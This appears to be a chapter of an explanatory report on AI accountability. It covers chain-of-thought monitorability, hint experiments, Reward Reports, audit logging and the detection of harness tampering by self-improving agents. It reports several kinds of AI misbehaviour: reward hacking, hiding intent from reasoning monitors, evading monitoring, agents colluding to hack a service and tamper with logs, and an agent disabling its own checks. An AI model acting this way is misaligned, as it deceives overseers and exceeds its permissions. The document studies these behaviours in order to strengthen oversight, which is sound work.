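A chain of thought is faithful if it states what caused the agent's action, and useful to a monitor if it reveals enough to catch a problem. OpenAI measures usefulness, which it calls monitorability. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain this choice by arguing that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure. In their example, a model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its account is then incomplete, but anyone who knows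 that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it.

The choice matters for accountability. Suppose the agent cites the 30-day limit before every refusal but actually refuses because the customer has few past orders. A monitor could correctly predict every refusal from this reasoning, but the woman would still have the wrong reason. Such an account may satisfy the shop's engineers, but she needs a faithful one for her appeal.

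*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways in which a model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the text may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Each fault needs a different test. Researchers can plant a cue and check whether the reasoning mentions it, alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model does worse.

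### The hint experiments

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test with planted cues. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer or a line of data that appears to contain the answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which describes a later, similar experiment on more models. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs of honesty.

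Chen and colleagues also found that more reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made models mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints as a form of reward hacking, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

The training reward explains much of why a model's stated reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for copying hints but not for mentioning them, it increasingly followed wrong hints too but seldom mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training procedure made the model mention hints substantially more often, so a low rate isn't inevitable.

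Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models mentioned it 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference, which are that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his definition of a mention was broader. Scores also depended on how mentions were judged. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% when a language model judged its reasoning and 98.9% under a procedure that began with a keyword search. A mention rate from one study therefore can't be applied to an agent in a different setting.

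Models mentioned a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as their own previous answer. If the same pattern holds for refund agents, their reasoning may be least informative about ordinary influences, such as how they treated the last few customers.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The instructions were only to choose an answer, so the models had little reason to mention hints in their answers. But a shop's customers normally see the answer and not the reasoning.

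Deciding whether a hint caused an answer is harder than it looks, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Guan and colleagues therefore run each question 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. They define the effect of the hint as

effect = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the share of runs with the hint that show the behaviour of interest, and p₀ is the share without it. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 24 of 30 with it. The effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is three quarters of 0.8. About a quarter of the hinted answers would probably have occurred anyway, and no single run shows whether it belongs to that quarter. Young ran each question once in each condition, with settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible, so some of his apparent failures to mention a hint may be chance changes of answer.

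Chance variation can also look like a trend. One of OpenAI's tests seemed to show monitorability falling late in training. Guan and colleagues then used some of the runs to select cases with a real effect and the rest to measure monitorability in those cases. Too few cases passed the selection to give a reliable figure for the later stages.

### Why developers try not to train on the reasoning

A developer who finds "Let's hack" in an agent's reasoning may want to penalise it. Baker and colleagues studied such penalties in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). As Davies and Bearman summarise, penalising particular content puts pressure on an agent to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour or by leaving out the words. If the behaviour still earns reward, leaving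 out the words scores higher, so the agent acts as badly as before while its reasoning looks better.

This finding is the main reason for the advice not to reward or punish the reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues warn that pressure can also be indirect, for example when the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning. They make no recommendation on whether to show users the reasoning, because a company that publishes it will want it to look respectable and may start training it to look that way. A rule that gave every customer the agent's reasoning could therefore make the reasoning less informative. Korbak and colleagues also think a developer could reasonably choose to supervise the reasoning if doing so greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the model only slightly harder to monitor.

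According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI's stated aim is to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought. This requires hiding the reasoning from the language models that grade an agent's work during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in part of the training of several models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs. Anthropic made a similar mistake with about 8% of the training episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that this error went unnoticed for a long time, and that Anthropic had already found a smaller one in one of the same models.

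OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant. The reviewer at Redwood Research, a group that works on the risks of misaligned AI, mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the additional worry. Some worry remains because a model might mention a dangerous goal in only one of every thousand affected runs. If the grader marked down only those runs, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. Outsiders can't easily refine that estimate because the amount of reinforcement learning involved is a commercial secret.

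### From reassurance to decline

In December 2025, the evidence for relying on readable reasoning was fairly good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported results from 13 evaluations. Some changed the agent's situation and tested whether a monitor could tell why the agent's behaviour changed. Others tested whether a monitor could identify the steps an agent had taken or predict a property of its output, such as reward hacking. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did little to reduce monitorability. However, monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

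The study also found that developers could make an agent somewhat easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model can come close to the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, but it needs more computing power. This could be a worthwhile tradeoff for a refund agent, which doesn't need the strongest model available.

Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered another reason for confidence in a model's stated reasoning. A model that can't deliberately shape its reasoning will have difficulty hiding anything in it.

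GPT-6 Astra weakened both reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reported that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It says its worries rest mostly on these adversarial tests, but a passage of Astra's system card, reprinted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell in the standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths", so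 shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This may well reflect a real improvement, but if the flags depended partly on reading the reasoning, a model that wrote down less incriminating material would also receive fewer of them. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

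Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman cite Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than an earlier version. However, Anthropic's measurements of unfaithful reasoning have been improving in more powerful models. The developers define and test these properties differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the models.

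Astra's design may matter more than its scores. Davies and Bearman note that it can complete a much larger set of tasks with no written reasoning, and that press reports say it uses a "looped transformer" architecture, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Such a model can pass information through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it can take more steps without text, which weakens the argument from necessity. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

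Readable reasoning is still worth preserving, because a monitor that catches some misbehaviour is useful and the 2025 results show how much a developer would lose without it. But the value of readable reasoning for accountability depends on choices about training and architecture that outsiders rarely see and a developer can reverse with its next model. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish comparable measurements and give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclose part of what they ask for. They also observe that OpenAI released Astra despite the scrutiny its figures attracted, so publicity alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

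### Reasoning as evidence after harm

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. OpenAI has said that its monitor of the agents' reasoning would probably have caught this, but the monitor wasn't running. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened.

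A record of actions is better evidence of what an agent did than its stated reasoning, because it can show which computer the agent reached, which file it changed and when. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted. For example, Anthropic's models attacked real systems during tests in 2026, and Anthropic explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The commands would look the same whether or not the model treated the targets as real. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether several agents colluded, which actions alone will seldom show.

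Records of actions, like stated reasoning, can be false. Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs. A company can guard against this by having a separate program record actions where the agent can't alter them. It can protect the text of the reasoning in the same way, but the reasoning may still be false.

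An investigator should also treat an incriminating account differently from an innocent one. If an agent writes that it will stall a customer until she gives up, and then asks her for the same photograph three times, the text and the actions support each other. An innocent account proves much less. Suppose an ombudsman thinks it equally likely that the woman's few past orders did or did not influence the refusal. Let m be the chance that the agent mentions such an influence when there is one, and assume it never mentions one that isn't there. If the reasoning contains no mention of past orders, the probability that they mattered is

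(1 − m)/(2 − m)

At the 25% rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an omission lowers the probability only from 50% to 43%. At 89.9%, the best rate in Young's study, it lowers the probability to 9%. An omission is much more informative from some models than from others, so the ombudsman needs a rate measured on similar cases to interpret it.

Investigators can also question the agent afterwards. In a 2025 study, OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, made the model easier to monitor, but mainly when the monitor could read the new reasoning as well as the new answer. These results, which OpenAI calls preliminary, suggest that an investigator who sees only the agent's answer is missing its reasoning, which is more informative.

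Obtaining the agent's reasoning may be the hardest step. Developers have reason to withhold it, because competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A shop that rents its model may therefore have only a summary. Even the full text may need interpreting. OpenAI's report on another case of misbehaving agents printed plain-language "translations" beside extracts from their reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose giving governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators access to the reasoning. An ombudsman might qualify, but the woman's lawyer probably wouldn't.

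## Documenting what a system was built to optimise

Neither experiments on the refund agent nor its written reasoning can show why the shop rewarded it for closing conversations. Someone at the shop chose that reward, presumably for a reason, and could have written the reason down at the time.

### The gap beside model cards

Developers already have several kinds of document for describing their work. A datasheet describes a dataset, including where it came from and how it was collected. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and test results. A system card covers a whole product, and AI companies mostly use it to report safety tests when they release a model.

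Gilbert and colleagues argue that publishing a new model card each time a system is retrained is not enough for accountability. If a shop did this for its refund agent, the cards would give the agent's scores in March and in June, but not how its refusals had affected customers in between. They would also leave out why the designers used machine learning at all, what they expected from it and what evidence would have changed their minds. If customers reach the agent through the same chat window throughout, they may never notice that the model behind it has changed.

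Designers can fill this gap with a Reward Report, in which they explain what they want the system to optimise. They keep revising the explanation for as long as the system runs. The report supplements older documents such as datasheets and model cards, which designers can refer to for the details of a test.

### The six parts of the template

The right-hand column shows what the refund shop might enter.

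| Part | What the designers record | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, how to contact them, and when this reward function applies | In use since 1 March |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the planning horizon, the case for learning over fixed rules, the measures inside and outside the reward, and known reward hacking | The shop monitors successful appeals but does not reward them |
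| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects, whether it explains itself, and how people can contest its decisions | It replaces the complaints desk, and customers can appeal to a manager |
| Implementation | The make-up of the reward, the training environment, the measurements, the algorithm, the data, and any technical tricks with a large effect | One point for each closed conversation, less the money paid out |
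| Evaluation | Tests before release, how well they predict real use, and the standards the system must meet | Simulated customers never write to an ombudsman |
| System maintenance | The date of the next review, events that would bring it forward, and a changelog | Review at once if more than 5% of refusals fail on appeal |

Gilbert and colleagues separate performance metrics, which form part of the reward, from oversight metrics, which designers monitor without rewarding. Designers have to explain why they left an oversight metric out of the reward. They often have a good reason, because an agent gains nothing by gaming an unrewarded metric. If the refund agent learned to wear customers down, its reward would still be high, and the rate of successful appeals might be the only metric to get worse.

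Reviews follow a schedule, but Gilbert and colleagues suggest that some events should prompt one early, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a group with the power to require an audit. At each review, the designers add to the changelog what they changed, why, and what they have learned since the last version. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the key difference between a Reward Report and other documentation. It also records what the designers foresaw, which will matter if somebody later claims that a problem could not have been foreseen.

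The designers or the organisation running the system write the report, and they must state who completed it. Users can then compare the stated goal with their own experience. In their 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues also intended the reports for trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups. They wanted third parties to be able to audit design choices and litigants to contest them. They recommended making the reports part of external oversight wherever reinforcement learning is used in a safety-critical setting.

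### Four example reports

Gilbert and colleagues filled in the template for four systems, including BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from users. Members of Meta's team helped with the report. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they approved only about 4% of messages from the largest version and flagged about 1% as off-topic and another 1% as nonsensical. Meta planned to train the chatbot on this feedback, but if people react only to exceptional messages, the chatbot could be much worse than the feedback suggests. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model or what would prompt it to. Users who objected to a message could do little more than vote it down.

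MovieLens, a film recommender that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997, has a much simpler objective. Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed its report from a published history of the project. It ranks films by this score:

score = 0.9 × predicted rating + 0.1 × popularity

Predicted rating and popularity are both rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, and popularity depends on how many ratings a film received in the past ten days. A film with 0.8 for predicted rating and 1 for popularity scores 0.82, so it appears above a film with 0.9 for predicted rating and 0 for popularity, which scores 0.81. Before November 2014, when the researchers added popularity to the score, the film with the higher predicted rating would have appeared first.

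The MovieLens report also describes how a technical choice burdened users. In 2003 the researchers switched to an algorithm that needed more information about newcomers, so they required 15 ratings before the system would recommend anything. This took people 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% never finished. The researchers later replaced the requirement with a quicker way of asking about tastes.

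The report on MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns board games and Atari games, shows how little an outsider may be able to fill in. Gilbert and colleagues entered "Not documented" for technical tricks and left the entries on limitations and the validity of tests blank. Blank entries still have some use, because a regulator can see from them what to request.

The most detailed report describes a deployment that never happened. Project Flow is real software for simulating traffic, but Gilbert and colleagues imagined that Caltrans, California's transport department, had used it to train a policy for a busy motorway exit near Oakland. The policy advises self-driving cars on when to speed up or brake, and at each moment it earns

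r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − h, 0)

Here v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, 25 is the desired speed, and h is the time gap in seconds between each guided car and the vehicle ahead. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one guided car follows the vehicle ahead by 0.6 seconds, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.04 = 19.96. Following that closely reduces the reward by only as much as slowing the traffic by 0.04 metres per second. A crash ends the simulation and forfeits all later reward, which also favours keeping cars apart. Still, an official who did this calculation would have good reason to ask how the designers chose 0.1.

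In the invented changelog, officials report in April 2021 that the policy is holding up diesel vehicles near the exit. They start monitoring the effect but don't change the reward, because they have seen no increase in accidents or complaints from drivers. By June, more diesel vehicles are driving through nearby residential streets and residents are complaining about the noise. Officials find the cause by reading earlier entries. The April entry would also show that they knew of the problem ten weeks before they called an emergency meeting. The example illustrates well what a changelog is for, but it isn't evidence that a real one would work as well.

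### A report for the video service

Suppose that the company behind the video service discussed earlier sets its discount factor at 0.6. The decent series, B, then has a return of 7.5, compared with 7 for C, which brings people back compulsively, and 6.5 for the sensational clip, A. The company's report might include these entries:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Each viewer's total watch time, with a discount factor of 0.6. Below 0.5 the service favours A, and above 0.67 it favours C. |
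| Metrics rejected | Clicks, because sensational clips attract them. Viewers' answers to "Are you glad you watched this?", because few people reply. The company monitors the answers instead. |
| People affected | Viewers, especially children and people trying to watch less, and the makers of clips and series. |
| Known ways to game the score | The service can make people return compulsively. Makers can pad their videos. A video can play to an empty room. |
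| Conditions for revision | Every three months, and at once if the company changes the discount factor or if videos like C are worth more than 4.2 in later sessions. |

The limit of 4.2 is based on the returns. At a discount factor of 0.6, the weights on all later sessions add up to 1.5, so a video worth 1 at first and x in each later session has a return of 1 + 1.5x. This exceeds B's return of 7.5 when x is above about 4.33. C is currently worth 4 in each later session, so with a limit of 4.2 the company would get a warning before the service switched to C.

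A regulator with this report can ask more specific questions than whether the algorithm is fair. She can request the results of training at 0.55 and 0.65, ask when somebody first noticed C, and find out who receives the warning at 4.2 and whether that person can stop the service. She can also ask whether 4, a figure she might not have known to ask for without the report, is an average. If C is worth 4.5 to teenagers in later sessions, its return for them is 7.75. A service that treats viewers individually would then show them C, even if the average for all viewers were still below the limit.

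### What developers publish

There is little sign that companies have adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues set up a public collection and invited contributions, but they wrote the paper's four examples themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the reports among a dozen ways of documenting AI, so researchers at least know of the idea.

The Index is more useful as a count of what agent developers disclose. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. The newer edition covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues checked each agent for eight items about safety, evaluation and social impact, and found no public information in 135 of the 240 cases. The gap was largest, at 66%, for business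 platforms, where a shop would probably build a refund agent. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent and not just its underlying model.

These counts probably make developers look somewhat less careful than they are, because the Index excludes unpublished tests and tests of the model alone. The two editions also chose their agents differently, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

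None of the 45 items that the newer edition of the Index records for each agent concerns rewards or training environments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only one with information on all eight safety items. According to its entry, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model to recognise and refuse malicious instructions. The entry gives the aim of this training, but not what earned a reward, how large the reward was or what the practice tasks looked like. Anthropic may publish more elsewhere, but all eight safety items can evidently be filled in without a description of the agent's rewards.

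System cards report how a model behaves in tests, such as the fall in monitorability that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra. Readers can't infer from those results which rewards produced them. Some developers also publish long statements of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Users can hold a company to its statement, but training may have rewarded something else. OpenAI did not know that it was rewarding metaphors about goblins, so it could not have disclosed this in a statement of its intentions.

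New laws have led developers to publish more documents, though mostly about other risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its safety practices fit requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers catastrophic risks from OpenAI's most capable models, so it is unlikely to help a customer dispute a refund.

### Documents that can stop a training run

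A company can leave half of a Reward Report blank and carry on training, but a safety case has to reach a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. If the argument has a serious gap, the company has not shown that its system is safe, and a reviewer with the necessary authority can refuse permission to deploy it.

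The video company might argue that its service will not promote compulsive viewing because C's return is lower than B's for every group of viewers. The figure of 4.5 for teenagers would refute this argument, so the company would have to change the reward or find a better argument before going ahead.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning continues. A safety case for training is harder to make than one for deployment, because training may produce behaviour nobody has seen yet. The developer has to rely on what it already knows, including the reward, the training environment, the barriers around the agents and the results of earlier runs. A well-kept Reward Report would already contain much of this.

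OpenAI had halted such training only a month before. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, and that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the run stayed on hold until 28 August. So a leading developer can delay a major run, at least briefly, but OpenAI decided when to stop and resume. A safety case would make a developer accountable in Bovens's sense only if the developer had to defend it to a forum. A safety team would be a weak forum if the managers who wanted the run could overrule it.

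### Where the reports could fail

The people who write a Reward Report have an interest in making the system look good. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot, which sells an agent builder, discloses that a security firm tested its product but gives neither the methods nor the results. Even an honest report can reassure people too much. The MovieLens report states that nobody has observed reward hacking or misalignment, but also that the system's data are too coarse to detect the effects of its recommendations.

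In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues propose that third parties audit the reports and that courts hear challenges to them. They also envisage designers in safety-critical fields becoming more like civil engineers, with credentials that public authorities certify. This could make a real difference, since an engineer can lose her licence for signing a false statement about a bridge, whereas the designer of a video recommender usually has no licence.

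Companies may also object that their rewards are trade secrets. A discount factor of 0.6 is probably of little value to a competitor, but a large collection of training environments might be valuable. Secrecy can also make the measure harder to manipulate, because anyone who knows that MovieLens counts ratings from the past ten days knows how to push a film up the list. One compromise would be to give regulators the full report in confidence and publish the objective, the people affected and the changelog. The customer's lawyer would benefit less than the regulator, and might still need a court order to see the rest.

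Keeping the reports up to date takes work. In the Project Flow example, officials from three public bodies meet about every six weeks, which would be hard for a small company with a chatbot to match. Gilbert and colleagues make designers responsible for the updates, and they expect more systems to learn in real time instead of weekly or daily. Even so, designers need to write a new entry only when the goals, the assumptions or the observed effects change, which should happen much less often than changes to the weights.

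Rewards are harder to document when they come from learned models. Gilbert and colleagues anticipated such rewards, and the template includes a question about the form of any model that supplies them. But a model's form reveals little about what it rewards. OpenAI could have accurately described the network that scored its Nerdy personality without mentioning goblins. Designers would also need to test the scoring model, for example by giving it pairs of answers that differ in only one respect and recording which scores higher. They would find only the preferences they thought to test for.

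Automated design makes it harder to give reasons for design changes, because the shop may be able to say only that a new version scored better. Gilbert and colleagues intend their reports for data-driven optimisation in general, whether or not its designers call it reinforcement learning, so the shop could report on the search itself, including how designs were scored, which practice tasks were used and which parts of the program the search could edit. Nobody could justify every edit, but a program can record the edits automatically, along with what the agent does at work.

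A shop that rents its model may be unable to complete a report. Almost all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' Index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The developer of such a model knows what its training rewarded but knows little about the shop's customers. The shop has that knowledge but can't inspect the training. The woman's lawyer might therefore need a report from each, and it may be nobody's job to check that the two fit together.

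## Recording and auditing what agents do and how they change

An investigator can learn from a Reward Report what the shop wanted its refund agent to achieve. But to settle the complaint from the woman with the headphones, the investigator also needs records of what the agent did on the afternoon she dealt with it and how it had changed by then.

### What an investigator has to establish

The shop can change the agent's model, harness or memory at any time, so a record of which version acted has to cover all three. It might contain the model's exact version and a cryptographic hash of the harness and memory, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* that engineers have no established practices for versioning agents or detecting drift in their behaviour. Their paper is a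 manifesto, so this is a judgement and not a survey result.

The investigator also needs the information the agent used. Suppose the shop's policy counts 30 days from delivery, the headphones took five days to arrive, and the database gave the agent the date of purchase. The agent then worked from 34 days instead of 29, and the fault lies with whoever connected the database, regardless of what the agent had learned. A log that records only "looked up order" would not show the error.

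The investigator also needs to know whether the agent refused on its own authority, with a manager's approval, or because another agent told it to. If the shop uses an automated search to improve the harness, the investigator needs the history of harness versions, including the scores that led the search to keep each change.

Different parties may hold these records. The shop has the order and the harness, while the company that rents out the model has the model's full reasoning and knows when it last changed the weights. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed this problem among others. They point out that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event was an earlier tool call, whose log somebody else may control.

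### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues derive five requirements for an agent's records from the verdict an audit should reach. An audit has to identify an action, describe the context, decide whether the action complied with a stated policy, trace who or what was responsible, and include some guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. Each of these requires its own kind of record. The researchers turn the requirements into an Auditability Card, a short form for an agent's makers to complete, and add a question about missing logs.

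| Question on the card | Requirement | What the refund shop might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Action recoverability | Every database query with the data it returned, and every refund, refusal and voucher |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Lifecycle coverage | Retries, blocked attempts and approvals, but not work passed to the courier's agent |
| Which policies can a program check? | Policy checkability | "A manager must approve refusals above $200", but not "treat customers fairly" |
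| How far can an auditor trace responsibility? | Responsibility attribution | To the agent and the approving manager |
| What protects the record from changes? | Evidence integrity | The program signs each entry and links it to the one before |
| What happens if logs are missing? | None; this is a stress test | The shop relies on its payment provider's records |

It is easy to overlook the need for a log to cover an action's whole lifecycle, including blocked attempts and approvals. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell a straightforward task from an attempt to get around the policy. Even a good log can be ambiguous, because a missing approval may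 mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval.

Evidence integrity has four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, an append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, each entry in a hash-chained log contains the fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. At the highest, a digital signature lets an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it. A shop that holds its own signing key could still rewrite the whole log and sign it again, so it would be safer to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day.

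Nian and colleagues provide evidence for parts of this scheme. Their program Aegis intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Aegis also signed and hash-chained its records, yet the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, far less than a language model takes to respond, so good logs need not slow an agent down much. Reconstructing events without logs is far harder. Another of their tools hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. With all agent identities removed, it attributed the text correctly only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods they tested.

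These tests all used the researchers' own tools, and nobody has yet fully audited a working agent under the scheme. The paper's only card, for Aegis, is partial. Nian and colleagues do not say how complete a log has to be, and they limit the policies to rules that a program can check. The customer's complaint might well be about fairness, which an auditor could not judge from any field in the log.

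### Knowing whose agent it was

A log at the shop does not help a courier or a bank that has dealt with an unknown agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that would show the other party which agent it is dealing with, and activity logs of what the agent received and did. If the refund agent instructed a courier to collect the headphones, the courier could store the identifier with the order. An investigator could later match the courier's records to the shop's.

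Another proposal, from South and colleagues in 2025, would give an agent a signed token that states who authorised it and what it may do. Nian and colleagues note that this covers the moment of authorisation but not what happens afterwards, and that Chan and colleagues outline their mechanisms without building a complete audit system. Both proposals seem sensible, but an identifier will help only if the parties that deal with agents ask for it, and an attacker has good reason not to supply one.

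### Logs that can be replayed

Most agent programs keep a log separate from the work itself, so the log can leave out something that affected the result. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which instead derives the agent's current state from the log, a technique known as event sourcing. Every change is an event in an append-only log, and the program processes the events in order to calculate the state. Each event has a number, a time, the name of whatever produced it and usually a pointer to the event that caused it.

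Replaying a run is difficult because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. ActiveGraph stores each response under a hash of the full request and reuses it in a replay instead of calling the model again. It can also compare a replay with the original and stop at the first event that differs. Because the responses are stored, replaying the refusal repeats the recorded run but can't show whether the agent would refuse the same customer tomorrow.

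An engineer can also fork a run, which means copying it up to a chosen event and continuing differently from there. For the woman with the headphones, the engineer could fork the run just before the agent read the order's age, change the age from 34 days to 29, and let the agent continue. The earlier steps could be replayed from the stored responses. The engineer would still need many forks to separate the effect of the five days from chance.

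In Nakajima's demonstration, ActiveGraph researched three companies and wrote a memo on each. The log contained 671 events, with enough detail to trace a claim in a memo back to the model request that produced it. The demonstration used stored responses throughout, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how it would perform under a heavy workload.

Rolling back an agent's changes to itself is still only a proposal. Because ActiveGraph stores an agent's rules as events, any change to them would be recorded, and an engineer could restore the earlier state. Nakajima says that the paper does not evaluate this and does not present a self-improving agent. Rollback also cannot undo the effects of what an agent has already done. If the shop restores last week's agent, the customers whom this week's agent refused will still be without their money.

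### Auditing edits to the harness

An agent that edits its own harness may damage the process meant to check it. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, disabled the detector for invented tool results. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) investigates how common such edits are. It defines harness tampering as an edit that breaks any of seven obligations of the improvement process, which include keeping records that match events, staying within permitted access and attributing results to the right version. It labels edits using only the code before and after the change, so an edit can count as tampering even if it was accidental or didn't help the agent.

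To test an auditor, researchers need to know which edits break an obligation, and real runs don't come with those labels. Wang and colleagues therefore took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, and had GPT-5.6 Sol plant pairs of edits in them. The two edits in each pair were at the same place in the code and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. This produced 1,765 test cases in which the auditor had to judge a particular piece of code and 1,801 in which it had to locate the tampering, with separate cases for training.

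Claude Opus 5 was the best auditor at judging a marked piece of code. It was right 90.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Finding the tampering was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. The much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%. A small open model trained for the task found 83.4%, but only by flagging almost everything, including 81.2% of the harmless edits. Even good auditors struggled to explain their findings; in the search task, Luna named the correct broken obligation for only 46% of the planted edits.

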